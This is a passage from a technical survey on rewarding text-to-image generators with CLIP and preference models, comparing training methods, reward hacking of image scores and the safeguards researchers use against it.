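Other automatic measures depend on CLIP to different degrees. A pattern that exploits an error in CLIP's image encoder may also inflate scores from PickScore, HPS and LAION's aesthetic predictor, which all build on CLIP. GenEval detects objects with a separate model but classifies colours with a CLIP model. ImageReward, which builds on BLIP, and the newer UnifiedReward, which builds on a large vision-language model, are less likely to share CLIP's errors.

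Even a measure with a different architecture can fail to reflect what people see. Shen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPS-v2.1 with several methods, then had five trained annotators grade the images for each of 500 prompts. The last column gives the share of images that received the highest of four grades for overall quality. SRPO is Shen and colleagues' method, which adds a different kind of reward to Direct-Align.

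| Generator | PickScore | ImageReward | GenEval | Graded "excellent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 22.67 | 1.115 | 0.678 | 5.3% |
| Trained with ReFL | 22.98 | 1.195 | 0.656 | 3.1% |
| Trained with DanceGRPO | 22.80 | 1.218 | 0.585 | 3.7% |
| Trained with SRPO | 23.04 | 1.118 | 0.665 | 29.4% |

ReFL and DanceGRPO raised two preference scores that were not used in training, but people gave their images fewer top grades. SRPO's images received far more top grades, although their ImageReward score hardly changed. GenEval scores reflected the decline in how well DanceGRPO's images matched their prompts, but not SRPO's improvement, because GenEval doesn't measure how realistic a picture looks.

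Xue and colleagues report a more favourable result for DanceGRPO, in which artists who judged FLUX on 240 prompts preferred the trained version. Shen and colleagues used only HPS as the reward, so a different mix of rewards may explain part of the disagreement. Only human ratings fully avoid the circularity, but most studies that use CLIP as a reward rely on automatic scores.

### CLIP as a second reward

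CLIP was most useful when Xue and colleagues combined it with HPS-v2.1. The table shows their results, with the original generator first in each group.

| Generator | Rewards | HPS-v2.1 | CLIP score | PickScore | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | none | 0.239 | 0.363 | 0.202 | 0.421 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | HPS | 0.365 | 0.380 | 0.217 | 0.521 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | HPS and CLIP | 0.335 | 0.395 | 0.215 | 0.522 |
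| FLUX.1-dev | none | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.224 | 0.659 |
| FLUX.1-dev | HPS | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.230 | 0.561 |
| FLUX.1-dev | HPS and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.228 | 0.687 |

Training FLUX on HPS alone cut GenEval from 0.659 to 0.561 and gave the images an unnatural, "oily" look, even for a simple prompt like a photo of a cup. Adding CLIP raised GenEval to 0.687, above the original generator's score, and made the images look more natural. HPS and PickScore still improved, but by less than with HPS alone. On Stable Diffusion, HPS alone raised GenEval by 0.1, and adding CLIP produced almost no further gain.

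The two rewards have different scales, so Xue and colleagues normalise each one within the group and add the advantages. Suppose the four images from the earlier example also have the HPS scores below.

| Image | CLIP score | CLIP advantage | HPS score | HPS advantage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | −1.34 | 0.28 | −1.26 | −2.61 |
| 2 | 0.32 | −0.45 | 0.36 | 1.26 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 1.08 |
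| 4 | 0.36 | 1.34 | 0.30 | −0.63 | 0.71 |

HPS alone would push the generator hardest towards the second image, and CLIP alone towards the fourth. Together they would push it hardest towards the third, which scores second highest on both.

A second reward that predicts overall preference poorly can still help if it falls when training on the first reward makes the images worse. CLIP did this on FLUX, where training on HPS alone lowered the CLIP score from 0.405 to 0.376 and GenEval also found a loss of prompt match. This fits the controlled tests, in which HPSv2 was slightly worse than CLIP at rejecting wrong captions. Adding plain CLIP to the reward restores some of this ability, which preference training weakened.

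It is harder to explain why CLIP makes the pictures less oily, since in theory a contrastive score ignores defects that wouldn't change the caption. Part of the effect may come from optimising HPS less strongly, as it ended at 0.343 instead of 0.372. Xue and colleagues' table has no HPS-only run that stopped at the same level, so it can't show how much of the effect comes from CLIP itself. Another explanation, from Shen and colleagues, is that HPS-v2.1 favours oversaturated images and CLIPScore favours underexposed ones, so the two biases partly offset each other, though they see this as only balancing one fault against another.

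SRPO tries to remove the bias within a single reward. It scores each image against two versions of the prompt, one with a wanted word such as "realistic" and one with an unwanted description, and takes the difference:

reward = image embedding · (wanted text embedding − unwanted text embedding)

Anything in the image that raises both scores equally cancels out. What remains depends on the contrast between the two descriptions.

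### Later tests of the combination

Later GRPO methods kept the pairing of HPS and CLIP. *Fine-Grained GRPO for Precise Preference Alignment in Flow Models* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2025) presents G2RPO, which adds randomness at one denoising step at a time, so differences in reward must come from that step. It then finishes each image several times, with coarser and finer denoising, and adds up the advantages. E-GRPO merges several late steps into one larger step so that the resulting images differ enough to compare.

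Zhang and colleagues compare six methods for training FLUX.1-dev, using each with HPS alone and with both rewards. Before this training, FLUX.1-dev has an ImageReward score of 1.089 and a CLIP score of 0.388.

| Method | ImageReward, HPS only | ImageReward, HPS and CLIP | CLIP score, HPS and CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DanceGRPO | 1.233 | 1.128 | 0.389 |
| BranchGRPO | 1.311 | 1.243 | 0.384 |
| TempFlowGRPO | 1.264 | 1.106 | 0.388 |
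| MixGRPO | 1.266 | 1.436 | 0.399 |
| G2RPO | 1.313 | 1.490 | 0.400 |
| E-GRPO | 1.324 | 1.494 | 0.401 |

Adding CLIP to the reward raised ImageReward for three methods and lowered it for the other three. PickScore moved in the same direction each time. The three methods that improved also raised the CLIP score to about 0.40, while the others left it close to where it started. TempFlowGRPO with both rewards barely differs from the untrained generator on any measure. The lower scores may therefore reflect weak optimisation of the combined reward rather than a harmful effect of CLIP.

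The advantage of combining HPS with CLIP is clearer on UnifiedReward. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, training on HPS alone lowered the score from 3.62 to between 3.42 and 3.55, depending on the method. Training on both gave 3.57 for DanceGRPO, 3.66 for MixGRPO and 3.78 for G2RPO. The two papers give identical figures for DanceGRPO and MixGRPO, so they are not independent replications.

Combining rewards also slows progress on each of them. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) used GRPO to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on CLIP, HPS-v2.1 and GenEval, separately and then together with equal weights. When each was the only reward, GenEval reached 0.96 and the CLIP score reached 0.301. In the mixture, they reached 0.77 and 0.280. All runs had the same number of training rounds, so longer training might narrow these gaps.

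### CLIP as the only reward

The strongest results for CLIP alone come from Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models*. Their method, ADRPO, varies how tightly each training example ties the generator to its original version. For an image with advantage A, which here is its CLIP score minus the average for that prompt, the loss is

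A × |v − u|² + (β₀ − A) × |v − v_original|²

The vector v is the direction the generator predicts from a noisy version of the image, u is the direction that would lead back to the clean image, and v_original is the original generator's prediction. Fan and colleagues set β₀ to 1 and limit A to between −1 and 1. At A = 1, the second term is zero and the generator learns to reproduce the image. At A = −1, the first term pushes the generator away from the image, while the second pulls it towards its original behaviour with double strength. ADRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the scale of the CLIP score matters again.

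Fan and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter version of Stable Diffusion 3. They compared ADRPO with RAFT and with their own earlier method. RAFT keeps the highest-scoring images and trains the generator on them. The earlier method gives higher-scoring images more weight and uses a fixed penalty for changing the generator. They measured variety as the average distance between the CLIP embeddings of generated images.

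| Generator | CLIP score × 100 | Variety | Predicted aesthetics | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 29.27 | 5.08 | 5.53 | 0.97 | 20.81 |
| RAFT | 29.35 | 1.85 | 4.54 | 0.22 | 19.21 |
| Weighting, fixed penalty | 31.42 | 3.86 | 5.29 | 1.22 | 20.97 |
| ADRPO | 32.97 | 5.13 | 6.27 | 1.61 | 22.78 |

ADRPO improved every measure, although CLIP was the only reward. RAFT hardly raised the CLIP score, lost most of the variety in its images and did worse on the other three measures. The results of training on CLIP therefore depend heavily on the method.

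ImageReward is the most useful check here, because variety, predicted aesthetics and PickScore all depend on CLIP models. Its rise from 0.97 to 1.61 suggests a real improvement, but the choice of prompts probably contributed to the rise. Both the training and the test prompts came largely from DrawBench, which tests counts, colours, positions and lettering. When many images get the content wrong, matching the prompt better can account for much of the gain in a preference score.

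Liang and colleagues' work on critic guidance also includes runs with CLIP as the only reward. They train a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward from a noisy image halfway through denoising. This lets them calculate a separate advantage for each step, whereas GRPO gives all the steps of an image the same one. The critic starts as a copy of the generator, which can already process noisy images. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the CLIP score rose from 0.225 to 0.343 with the critic, 0.334 with GRPO and 0.323 with DDPO. They evaluated each run with the same reward they used to train it, so this comparison has the same circularity as DanceGRPO's.

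Shen and colleagues judged CLIP less favourably. They ran SRPO with CLIP ViT-H/14, PickScore and HPS-v2.1 as rewards, all of which share a dual-encoder design. All three made FLUX's images more realistic and detailed, but the gains with CLIP were limited. They attribute this to CLIP's lack of training on human preferences. Their evidence consists of sample images, without any counts.

These findings needn't conflict. Fan and colleagues trained a small generator on prompts that it often got wrong, whereas Shen and colleagues wanted a stronger generator to produce more realistic pictures, and CLIP is more useful for the first task.

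### Turning scores into preference pairs

For image generators, the DPO loss compares how well the new and original versions denoise the two images in a preference pair:

loss = −log sigmoid(−β × (Δ_chosen − Δ_rejected))

For each image, Δ is the new generator's denoising error minus the original's. Training lowers the loss by reducing the error on the chosen image relative to the error on the rejected one. The formula uses only the order of the two images, so a program can replace the human voter by choosing the image with the higher score, regardless of the size of the gap.

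When Wallace and colleagues introduced Diffusion-DPO in 2023, they also tested training on automatic scores instead of human votes. They relabelled image pairs from Pick-a-Pic with several such scores and trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on each set of labels. Training on CLIP's labels mainly improved prompt match, as measured by CLIP itself. Training on PickScore's labels gave broader gains and worked better than training on the original human votes, perhaps because PickScore averages over many voters.

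Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Follow-Your-Preference++*, made a wider comparison for inpainting, which is filling in a part of an image that the user has marked. For each prompt, they generated several candidates and used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as the chosen and rejected images. They did this with nine scores, and with random labels as a control. The table shows GPT-4's ratings of the results for two generators, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill, on the test sets BrushBench and EditBench. The ensemble combines several reward models.

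| Source of the labels | BrushNet, BrushBench | BrushNet, EditBench | FLUX.1 Fill, BrushBench | FLUX.1 Fill, EditBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | 79.4 | 57.0 | 83.9 | 67.0 |
| Random | 79.2 | 56.8 | 83.5 | 66.9 |
| CLIPScore | 79.7 | 57.5 | 83.9 | 67.0 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 59.6 | 84.2 | 67.1 |
| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 57.7 | 84.7 | 68.2 |
| Ensemble | 82.2 | 59.0 | 84.6 | 67.5 |

CLIP's labels improved BrushNet by at most half a point and made no difference to FLUX.1 Fill. Scores trained on human preferences helped more, with PickScore working best for BrushNet and HPSv2 for FLUX.1 Fill.

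On FLUX.1 Fill, training on CLIP's labels didn't raise the CLIP score, which went from 26.24 to 26.23 on BrushBench and from 27.10 to 27.07 on EditBench. Inpainting may be especially hard for CLIP because all the candidates for a prompt share the part of the picture outside the marked area. Their CLIP scores probably differ very little, but DPO still treats the top and bottom candidates as a clear preference.

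## When the score rises and the pictures get worse

Training against a score almost always raises it, but the pictures may get no better or even get worse. This is called reward hacking. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it more strictly, for a single image. Of the images a model could make for a prompt, some are acceptable to people. An image is hacked if its reward is higher than that of every acceptable image but people would judge it worse than all of them.

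An imperfect score invites this because a search for high scores is also a search for errors. Suppose the reward is r = q + e, where q is the image's quality and e is the score's error. If the two are independent and normally distributed, and ρ is the correlation between reward and quality, then

expected gain in quality = ρ² × gain in reward

On the ImageReward test set, CLIP's score has an estimated correlation of 0.33 with image quality. At that correlation, quality makes up 11% of any gain in the score and error makes up the other 89%.

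Quality still rises in this model, but slowly. It stalls or falls when the model's assumptions don't hold. An image that already shows everything in the prompt can't match it any better, but its cosine similarity can keep rising. Some changes that increase the error, such as printing the prompt across the image, also make the image worse.

### One image for many prompts

Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, looked for single images that CLIP scores highly for many unrelated texts. Their search maximises the lowest of the image's scores:

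maximise over images x: the minimum over k of cos(x, c_k)

Maximising the average instead could produce an image that fits a few texts very well and the others badly. The texts c_k were the titles and artists of ten famous works, such as the Mona Lisa and Guernica. The researchers searched in three ways:

- They started from random noise and followed the gradient for 1,000 steps.
- They evolved an image in the compressed image space of Stable Diffusion, using only CLIP's scores and not its weights.
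- They started from an ordinary picture and changed each pixel value by at most 15 of its 255 levels, so that the picture still looked much the same.

The real artworks scored between 0.27 and 0.33 with their own titles. The image made from noise scored 0.54 or 0.55 with all ten titles. The altered picture scored 0.45 to 0.49, and the evolved one 0.32 to 0.38. In a second test, an image made from noise for 25 ImageNet categories outscored 99.9% of the real photos in those categories and 87% of the photos in the 975 categories it was not made for.

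The modality gap between images and texts helps explain this. Two texts have an average cosine of about 0.51, so a vector at the centre of the text cone would have a cosine of about √0.51, or 0.71, with a typical text. Real images reach only about 0.3, even with their own captions. The space between the image and text cones therefore contains vectors that would outscore every real image for almost any text, and a search over pixels can reach some of them. The altered picture seems to have moved there, since its embedding had a cosine of only 0.29 with the original's.

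Freiberger and colleagues then shifted CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other. The image made from noise now outscored only 3.2% of the real photos instead of 99.9%. But when they searched again using the shifted model, they found an image that outscored 63.2%, so narrowing the gap between the embeddings makes the attack harder without preventing it. Similar attacks worked on BLIP and SigLIP. They did not test ALIGN.

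A text-to-image generator can't easily produce most of these images, so they show how far the score can go wrong rather than what training usually leads to. They resemble the pixel images that DeepMind evolved against a similar encoder. They also lose their high scores when cropped or partly covered, which supports scoring many random crops.

### What happens to trained generators

Ba and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, a fast generator that needs only four denoising steps, with CLIP as the only reward. During training, they also tracked HPS and two scores from their own earlier work. ICT estimates how much of the prompt's content the image contains, and HP predicts human preference. The table shows the change from the original generator.

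| Score | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
| ICT | +0.26% | +4.45% | +6.16% |
| HPS | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
| HP | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

The first 200 steps raised the CLIP score while barely lowering the preference scores. Between steps 300 and 400, the CLIP score gained only another 0.7 points while HP fell by 3.4. Both measures of prompt match kept rising, so the images got worse in other ways that people care about, at least as the preference models predict. The experiment included no human ratings.

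In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trade-off with a reward trained on human choices. They trained Janus-Pro, an open generator from DeepSeek, with HPS as the reward. The HPS and aesthetic scores rose, but the images matched their prompts less well, as measured by both an object detector and a vision-language judge. Shortly after 1,200 steps, the scores collapsed.

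The fall in prompt match depends partly on the test. On WISE, a set of prompts that require general knowledge, GPT-4o rated the smaller Janus-Pro's prompt match at 0.24 before HPS training and 0.30 after. The larger version's rating fell from 0.43 to 0.42.

Training with the object detector as the reward instead of HPS produced plain scenes centred on the requested objects and lowered the aesthetic scores. But every reward Hong and colleagues tried led to malformed objects, such as duplicated limbs, bent tennis rackets and a human body with a bear's head.

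The test of whether the rewards could detect visible defects used 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, but only one had a defect. A tie in score counts as half a correct answer.

| Score | Preferred the clean image | Ties | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 80% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 65% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 58% |
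| HPS | 108 | 0 | 53% |
| LAION's aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 42% |

With 202 pairs, the sampling error is about 7 points, so the result for HPS can't be distinguished from guessing. ArtifactReward has an advantage here because the researchers developed this detector themselves, using about 200 labelled images of the same kind.

The test did not include zero-shot CLIP, and the 53% for HPS can't be used as an estimate for it, because training on human choices changes what a CLIP model measures. The result does show that training CLIP on human choices is not enough to make its score sensitive to defects. In theory, the zero-shot CLIP score should also miss many defects, because a caption that mentions a racket still matches a picture of a bent one.

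### Staying close to the original, and stopping early

A KL penalty discourages the generator from producing images that the original would rarely make. The fooling image made from noise scores about 0.24 higher than a real artwork. With scores multiplied by 100 and β = 1, training would increase the fooling image's probability relative to the artwork's by a factor of e^24, or about 26 billion. That is harmless if the original generator would practically never produce the fooling image. But the penalty offers much less protection against a flaw that already appears in one of every thousand images the original makes.

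*GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the penalty slows improvement in real quality as well as in the reward.

Early stopping takes no extra computation, and in the CLIP-only run, stopping at step 200 would have avoided nearly all the loss. But developers can't tell from the reward when to stop, because it keeps rising as the images get worse. They need a second measure or people to look at the images.

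Ba and colleagues tested whether simple statistics could warn of reward hacking. When hacking began, the distributions of all their rewards shifted at once, so it was impossible to tell which one was causing it. Average scores also differed too much between prompts to work as a general warning.

For one prompt, though, the CLIP score fell as the images got worse. Human experts saw HPS-style damage from step 200 onwards, and the average CLIP score fell from 0.288 at step 100 to 0.159 at step 500. The average HPS also fell, from 0.256 to 0.224. CLIP may therefore be useful for monitoring a run even when it is a poor reward on its own, but one prompt is weak evidence for this.

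### Combining rewards

In Hong and colleagues' experiments with the larger Janus-Pro, combining HPS with the object detector raised GPT-4o's rating of prompt match to 0.48, against 0.42 for HPS alone and 0.44 for the detector alone. The images still had oversaturated colours and malformed objects, because neither reward penalised those faults reliably. Pairing HPS with CLIP made FLUX's pictures less oily, but it has a similar limitation, because the two models share an architecture and may fail to penalise the same faults.

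### Comparing the prompt with its near misses

TextNorm, from Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, changes how a reward is used. It checks whether the image fits the prompt c better than it fits similar prompts c_j with a different meaning:

TextNorm(x, c) = e^(r(x, c)/τ) / [ e^(r(x, c)/τ) + Σ_j e^(r(x, c_j)/τ) ]

For "two dogs", the contrasting prompts might be "three dogs" and "two cats". Simple rules can generate them for short prompts, and a language model can write them for longer ones.

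Kim and colleagues give CLIP scores for two pictures made for the prompt "a deer and an orange". The first picture scores 0.385 with that prompt and 0.368 with "a deer and two oranges", the highest-scoring alternative. The second scores 0.301 with the original prompt but 0.321 with "an orange-like deer". With their four contrasting prompts and CLIP's own temperature of 0.01, the formula gives the first picture 82% and the second 7%.

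The formula also gives a low result to images that match everything. If the ten artwork titles are used as contrasts for one another, the fooling image made from noise gets only about 7 to 18% for each title, while the real Mona Lisa gets more than 99.99% for its own. The result can't exceed 1, so a generator gains almost nothing by raising the score further once the image clearly matches its prompt better than the alternatives.

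To test rewards, Kim and colleagues collected three labels for each of 27,500 images. Each prompt had 50 images from a single generator, as in best-of-n selection. The table shows how often an image that people labelled good scored higher than one they labelled bad for the same prompt.

| Prompts | CLIP | PickScore | TextNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 67% | 75% | 79% |
| Number of objects | 60% | 73% | 81% |
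| Two different objects | 72% | 79% | 84% |

The version of TextNorm in this table combines PickScore and ImageReward, so contrasting prompts account for only part of the gain. With PickScore alone, contrasting prompts raised the average only from 76.4% to 78.0%, and adding ImageReward raised it to 82.2%. Randomly chosen contrasting prompts lowered the average to 64.1%. Nobody reports the result for TextNorm with CLIP as its only reward.

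Human raters compared images that TextNorm and CLIP had each selected from 64 candidates. They judged TextNorm's image the better match to the prompt in 57% of comparisons and the worse match in 9%, with the rest tied.

After reinforcement learning, the TextNorm-trained generator beat the original on prompt match by 51% to 15% but lost on image quality by 21% to 33%. Against a generator trained on PickScore, it won on prompt match by 42% to 25% and lost on quality by 10% to 47%. The TextNorm formula probably contributes to this loss because a defect that lowers the score equally for every prompt cancels out, so training with it discourages wrong content without discouraging ugly pictures.

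### Penalising defects directly

ArtifactReward addresses the faults that TextNorm does not. Its reward is the probability that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers "no" when asked whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. An automatic procedure refined the wording of the question using the labelled images, so the method needs very little human feedback.

Hong and colleagues added it to their other rewards. The table gives GPT-4o's ratings of the larger Janus-Pro on WISE.

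| Reward used in training | Prompt match | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |

The penalty more than reversed the loss of realism, but it erased most of the gain in aesthetics and left prompt match slightly below the original. It also requires running a model with 7 billion parameters on every training image, which removes much of a dual encoder's speed advantage.

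### Setting a separate target for each prompt

Ba and colleagues argue that reward hacking arises because training pushes every prompt towards the same high reward, although some prompts allow much higher rewards than others. The loss they criticise is a constant minus the reward, and the constant can't cause the problem by itself because it doesn't affect the gradient. Their argument is better understood as a claim that training keeps pushing for a higher reward after a prompt has reached its limit.

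Their method bases such a limit on the generator's own output. It makes 50 images per prompt, scores each with several rewards, and keeps the images that no other image equals or beats on every reward. These form the prompt's Pareto frontier. Optimal transport, which matches two sets of points so that the total distance between matched points is as small as possible, then pairs the weaker images with points on the frontier. Training reduces the distance between them, so the target is a combination of rewards that the generator has already achieved.

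Every 100 steps, GPT-4o also examines sample images for known signs of hacking. In a run that started with CLIP, HPS, ICT and HP, it found stripes and oversaturated colours at step 200, which are signs of hacking HPS. The program removed HPS and went back to step 100. At step 600, GPT-4o found the blurred, pixelated textures typical of CLIP, so the program removed CLIP too. The generator finished training with ICT and HP.

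Ten annotators preferred the final images to the original generator's 76% of the time, and to those from a weighted mix of all four rewards 80% of the time. The figure was only 61% against a generator trained on HP alone, so much of the benefit may come from HP rather than optimal transport. Making the initial images took about 12% of the training time, and each step became 3% slower.

### Why some studies find little hacking

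Wang and colleagues describe reward hacking with PickScore as relatively minor. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards and measured image quality with scores they had not used in training. They also repeated each run with a corrected version of GRPO.

| Reward | Steps | ImageReward, standard | ImageReward, corrected | UnifiedReward, standard | UnifiedReward, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
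| None | – | 1.06 | – | 3.31 | – |
| GenEval | 1,860 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 3.05 | 3.22 |
| Accurate lettering | 480 | 0.82 | 1.06 | 3.07 | 3.29 |
| PickScore | 1,020 | 1.40 | 1.47 | 3.46 | 3.54 |

Training on PickScore raised both independent scores. But with standard GRPO, the generator drew nearly identical faces from different starting noise and gave people distorted bodies. Neither score reflected these flaws. Ban and colleagues, who also trained on PickScore alone, saw image quality decline after an initial gain. So part of the disagreement is about how researchers measure quality.

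The optimiser matters too. GRPO limits how much one update can raise the probability of a high-scoring image. In flow models, though, the ratio ρ of new to old probability satisfies

log ρ = −|d|² / (2s²) − (d · noise) / s

where d is the shift in the centre of the sampler's bell curve and s is the curve's width. The first term is never positive, so ρ tends to stay below 1, and in the standard runs the upper limit never took effect. Wang and colleagues removed this term and evened out the updates across denoising steps. With the lettering reward, the corrected run reached almost the same reward (0.93 against 0.94), while ImageReward stayed at the original level instead of falling.

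Training length can't explain the differences between rewards in that table, because 480 steps on lettering did more measured damage than 1,020 steps on PickScore. Ba and colleagues add that each reward produces similar visible faults under different training methods. So the reward seems to determine the kind of damage, while the optimiser and the number of steps affect how soon it appears.

Newer preference models can also reward worse pictures. In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on HPSv3 for 500 steps, then asked it for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. The generator added a person who wasn't in the prompt, and HPSv3 still gave the image a high score.

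Shen and colleagues found that SRPO raised the share of images graded excellent for realism from 8.2% to 38.9% while the average HPS stayed at 0.289, the reverse of reward hacking. With the same basic training method and the ordinary HPS reward, HPS rose to 0.294 but the share for realism fell to 5.9%. SRPO's contrast between wanted and unwanted descriptions probably explains much of the difference, but SRPO also trained for only a third as many GPU hours, so it had less time to go wrong.

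The evidence conflicts on using CLIP as the only reward. Fan and colleagues' ADRPO raised preference scores along with the CLIP score, but preference scores fell in Ba and colleagues' study. The two studies differ in training method, prompts and generator, so it isn't possible to tell from them which difference mattered most.

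## What current image systems use as their reward

Few developers of leading image generators describe their rewards in detail. Alibaba's Qwen team does, and it trains its generator using rewards from vision-language models fitted to human ratings. The team does not use the CLIP score as a reward, but it still uses CLIP to filter training data.

### The rewards behind Qwen-Image-2.0

*Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (May 2026) listed five rewards: prompt match, aesthetics, portraits, following editing instructions, and keeping the unedited parts of a picture unchanged. Each came from human annotations, but the report did not name the underlying models. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gave more detail a month later.

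| Reward | Task | Model | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt match | generation | fine-tuned Qwen vision-language model | scores from 1 to 5 |
| Aesthetics | generation | fine-tuned Qwen vision-language model | scores from 1 to 5 for quality and for fidelity |
| Portraits | generation | fine-tuned Qwen vision-language model | separate scores for faces, skin and hair |
| Following instructions | editing | fine-tuned Qwen vision-language model | scores from 1 to 5 |
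| Same face after editing | editing | separate model that compares face embeddings | not stated |

The prompt-match reward puts the presence and number of objects first, then attributes, positions and actions. An image with missing objects or the wrong number of them gets a low score however good the rest is. The portrait reward deliberately favours attractive faces, a preference that Mannering and colleagues found to be an unintended bias in other reward models.

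The team chose scores over preference pairs after training an aesthetic reward on each kind of data and using both rewards to train the generator. The scores led to better textures and fewer flaws, but the evidence is sample images without counts. The annotation rules also differed, since the people comparing pairs had to consider how well the images matched the prompt before considering how they looked.

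These rewards can be hacked. When Xu and colleagues trained on all 40 denoising steps, the images deteriorated within a few iterations. They now train on selected steps, mostly early ones that determine the layout. The finished generator has an Arena rating of 1193, up from 1115, which corresponds to winning about 61% of direct comparisons with the old version.

That gain shows that the whole recipe works, but not that a CLIP-based reward would have done worse. The team dismisses CLIP-based rewards in one sentence, for "fixed architectures and poor cross-task generalization", and reports no test of one. In 2025, ByteDance also replaced the CLIP-based reward of its Seedream 2.0 image generator with vision-language models for Seedream 3.0, the largest with more than 20 billion parameters. OpenAI and Google, whose generators rank above Qwen's on the Qwen team's own benchmark, have published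 little about their rewards.

### How a vision-language model produces a score

VQAScore, introduced in 2024, turns the prompt into a question:

VQAScore(x, c) = P("Yes" | image x, "Does this figure show c?")

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the software can read the probability of "Yes" without generating an answer. This gives a graded score, which can differ between two images even when the model would answer "Yes" for both.

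The Qwen rewards extend the idea to five possible answers:

score = Σ s × P(s | image, prompt), for s from 1 to 5

If the model assigns a probability of 20% to a 3, 50% to a 4 and 30% to a 5, the score is 0.6 + 2.0 + 1.5 = 4.1. The model can also write out its reasoning about the image before scoring it.

HPSv3 does without words. A small network, the scoring head, takes the vision-language model's internal representation of the prompt and image and outputs one number. Training fits that number to preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. (Sources disagree on whether HPSv3 started from Qwen2-VL or Qwen2.5-VL. If it was the former, Su and colleagues' before-and-after comparison of HPSv3 also includes a change of base model.)

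All three designs process the prompt and image together, so unlike CLIP, they can relate particular words to particular regions of the image. Vision-language models have also been trained to answer questions about counts and positions.

A more capable model can be a worse reward. HPSv3 predicts human choices more accurately than PickScore, the preference-tuned CLIP, on most test sets. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately on each. A vision-language judge preferred the HPSv3-trained generator to the original in only 32.9% of comparisons, against 52.2% for the PickScore-trained one. On FLUX.1-dev, the figures were 50.7% and 60.8%. Training Stable Diffusion on HPSv3 raised its HPSv3 score by a third, but prompt match fell by about 14%.

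### Scoring against a written list

The same study measures prompt match with a checklist. Before training, Gemini 3 Pro breaks each prompt into yes-or-no questions, about 18 on average, and records which questions depend on others. During training, Qwen3.5-27B answers them for each image. The reward is the share of "yes" answers, and a question automatically counts as "no" if any question it depends on does.

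For "three red cups on a wooden table", the questions might be whether there are cups, whether there are three, whether they are red, whether there is a table, whether it is wooden, and whether the cups are on it. An image of two red cups on a wooden floor gets two of the six points. Without the dependency rule, the judge might accept the floor as the wooden surface and award a third. Ban and colleagues trained a generator without the rule, and it won 45.8% of comparisons against one trained with it.

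To check the judge, a human annotator answered 1,810 such questions about 100 images, and Qwen3.5-27B agreed on 91.9% of them. The checklist reward therefore needs no human votes for training, although people still have to verify that the judge is reliable.

In the October 2026 study of FLUX.2-dev, Ban and colleagues combined a checklist with a preference reward, either PickScore or their own Arena model (Qwen3.6-27B with a scoring head). They also added two safeguards against problems that these rewards missed.

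A second checklist penalises things the user did not ask for. It applies only to prompts that a language model has labelled "strict", such as a spaceship with no background, because extra details can improve a picture made from a looser prompt. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts for strictness, and their labels matched the model's in 89.5% of cases.

The other safeguard is a veto. The researchers examined 205 failures of a trained generator and found two recurring hacks, garbled lettering and photographic realism where the prompt had asked for another style. When a detector finds one of these, the preference reward p becomes

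p − max(p, 0)

The veto removes any positive reward from the detector and leaves a negative one unchanged, so the generator can't earn extra reward just by producing images that pass. With the Arena model, the veto gave a win rate of 63.5% against the original generator, compared with 52.6% when passing the detector earned points.

The table shows win rates against the original FLUX.2-dev according to two judges. "Both checklists" means the one for requested content and the one for unwanted additions. The last two rows show results from averaging the weights of a generator trained with the veto and one trained without it.

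| Rewards used in training | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore, with object and lettering rewards in some stages | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Content checklist alone | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Arena model alone | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| PickScore alone | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| Arena model and both checklists | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| PickScore and both checklists | 58.1% | 61.1% |
| Arena model, averaged weights | 66.0% | 57.2% |
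| PickScore, averaged weights | 62.6% | 62.3% |

The first row is a rare published test, on a current generator, of a recipe that includes CLIPScore, and the recipe did badly. But it also contained two preference-tuned CLIP models and switched tasks between stages, so the result can't be attributed to CLIPScore. All the results come from a single random seed, and the researchers chose the best checkpoints on the same 1,000 prompts.

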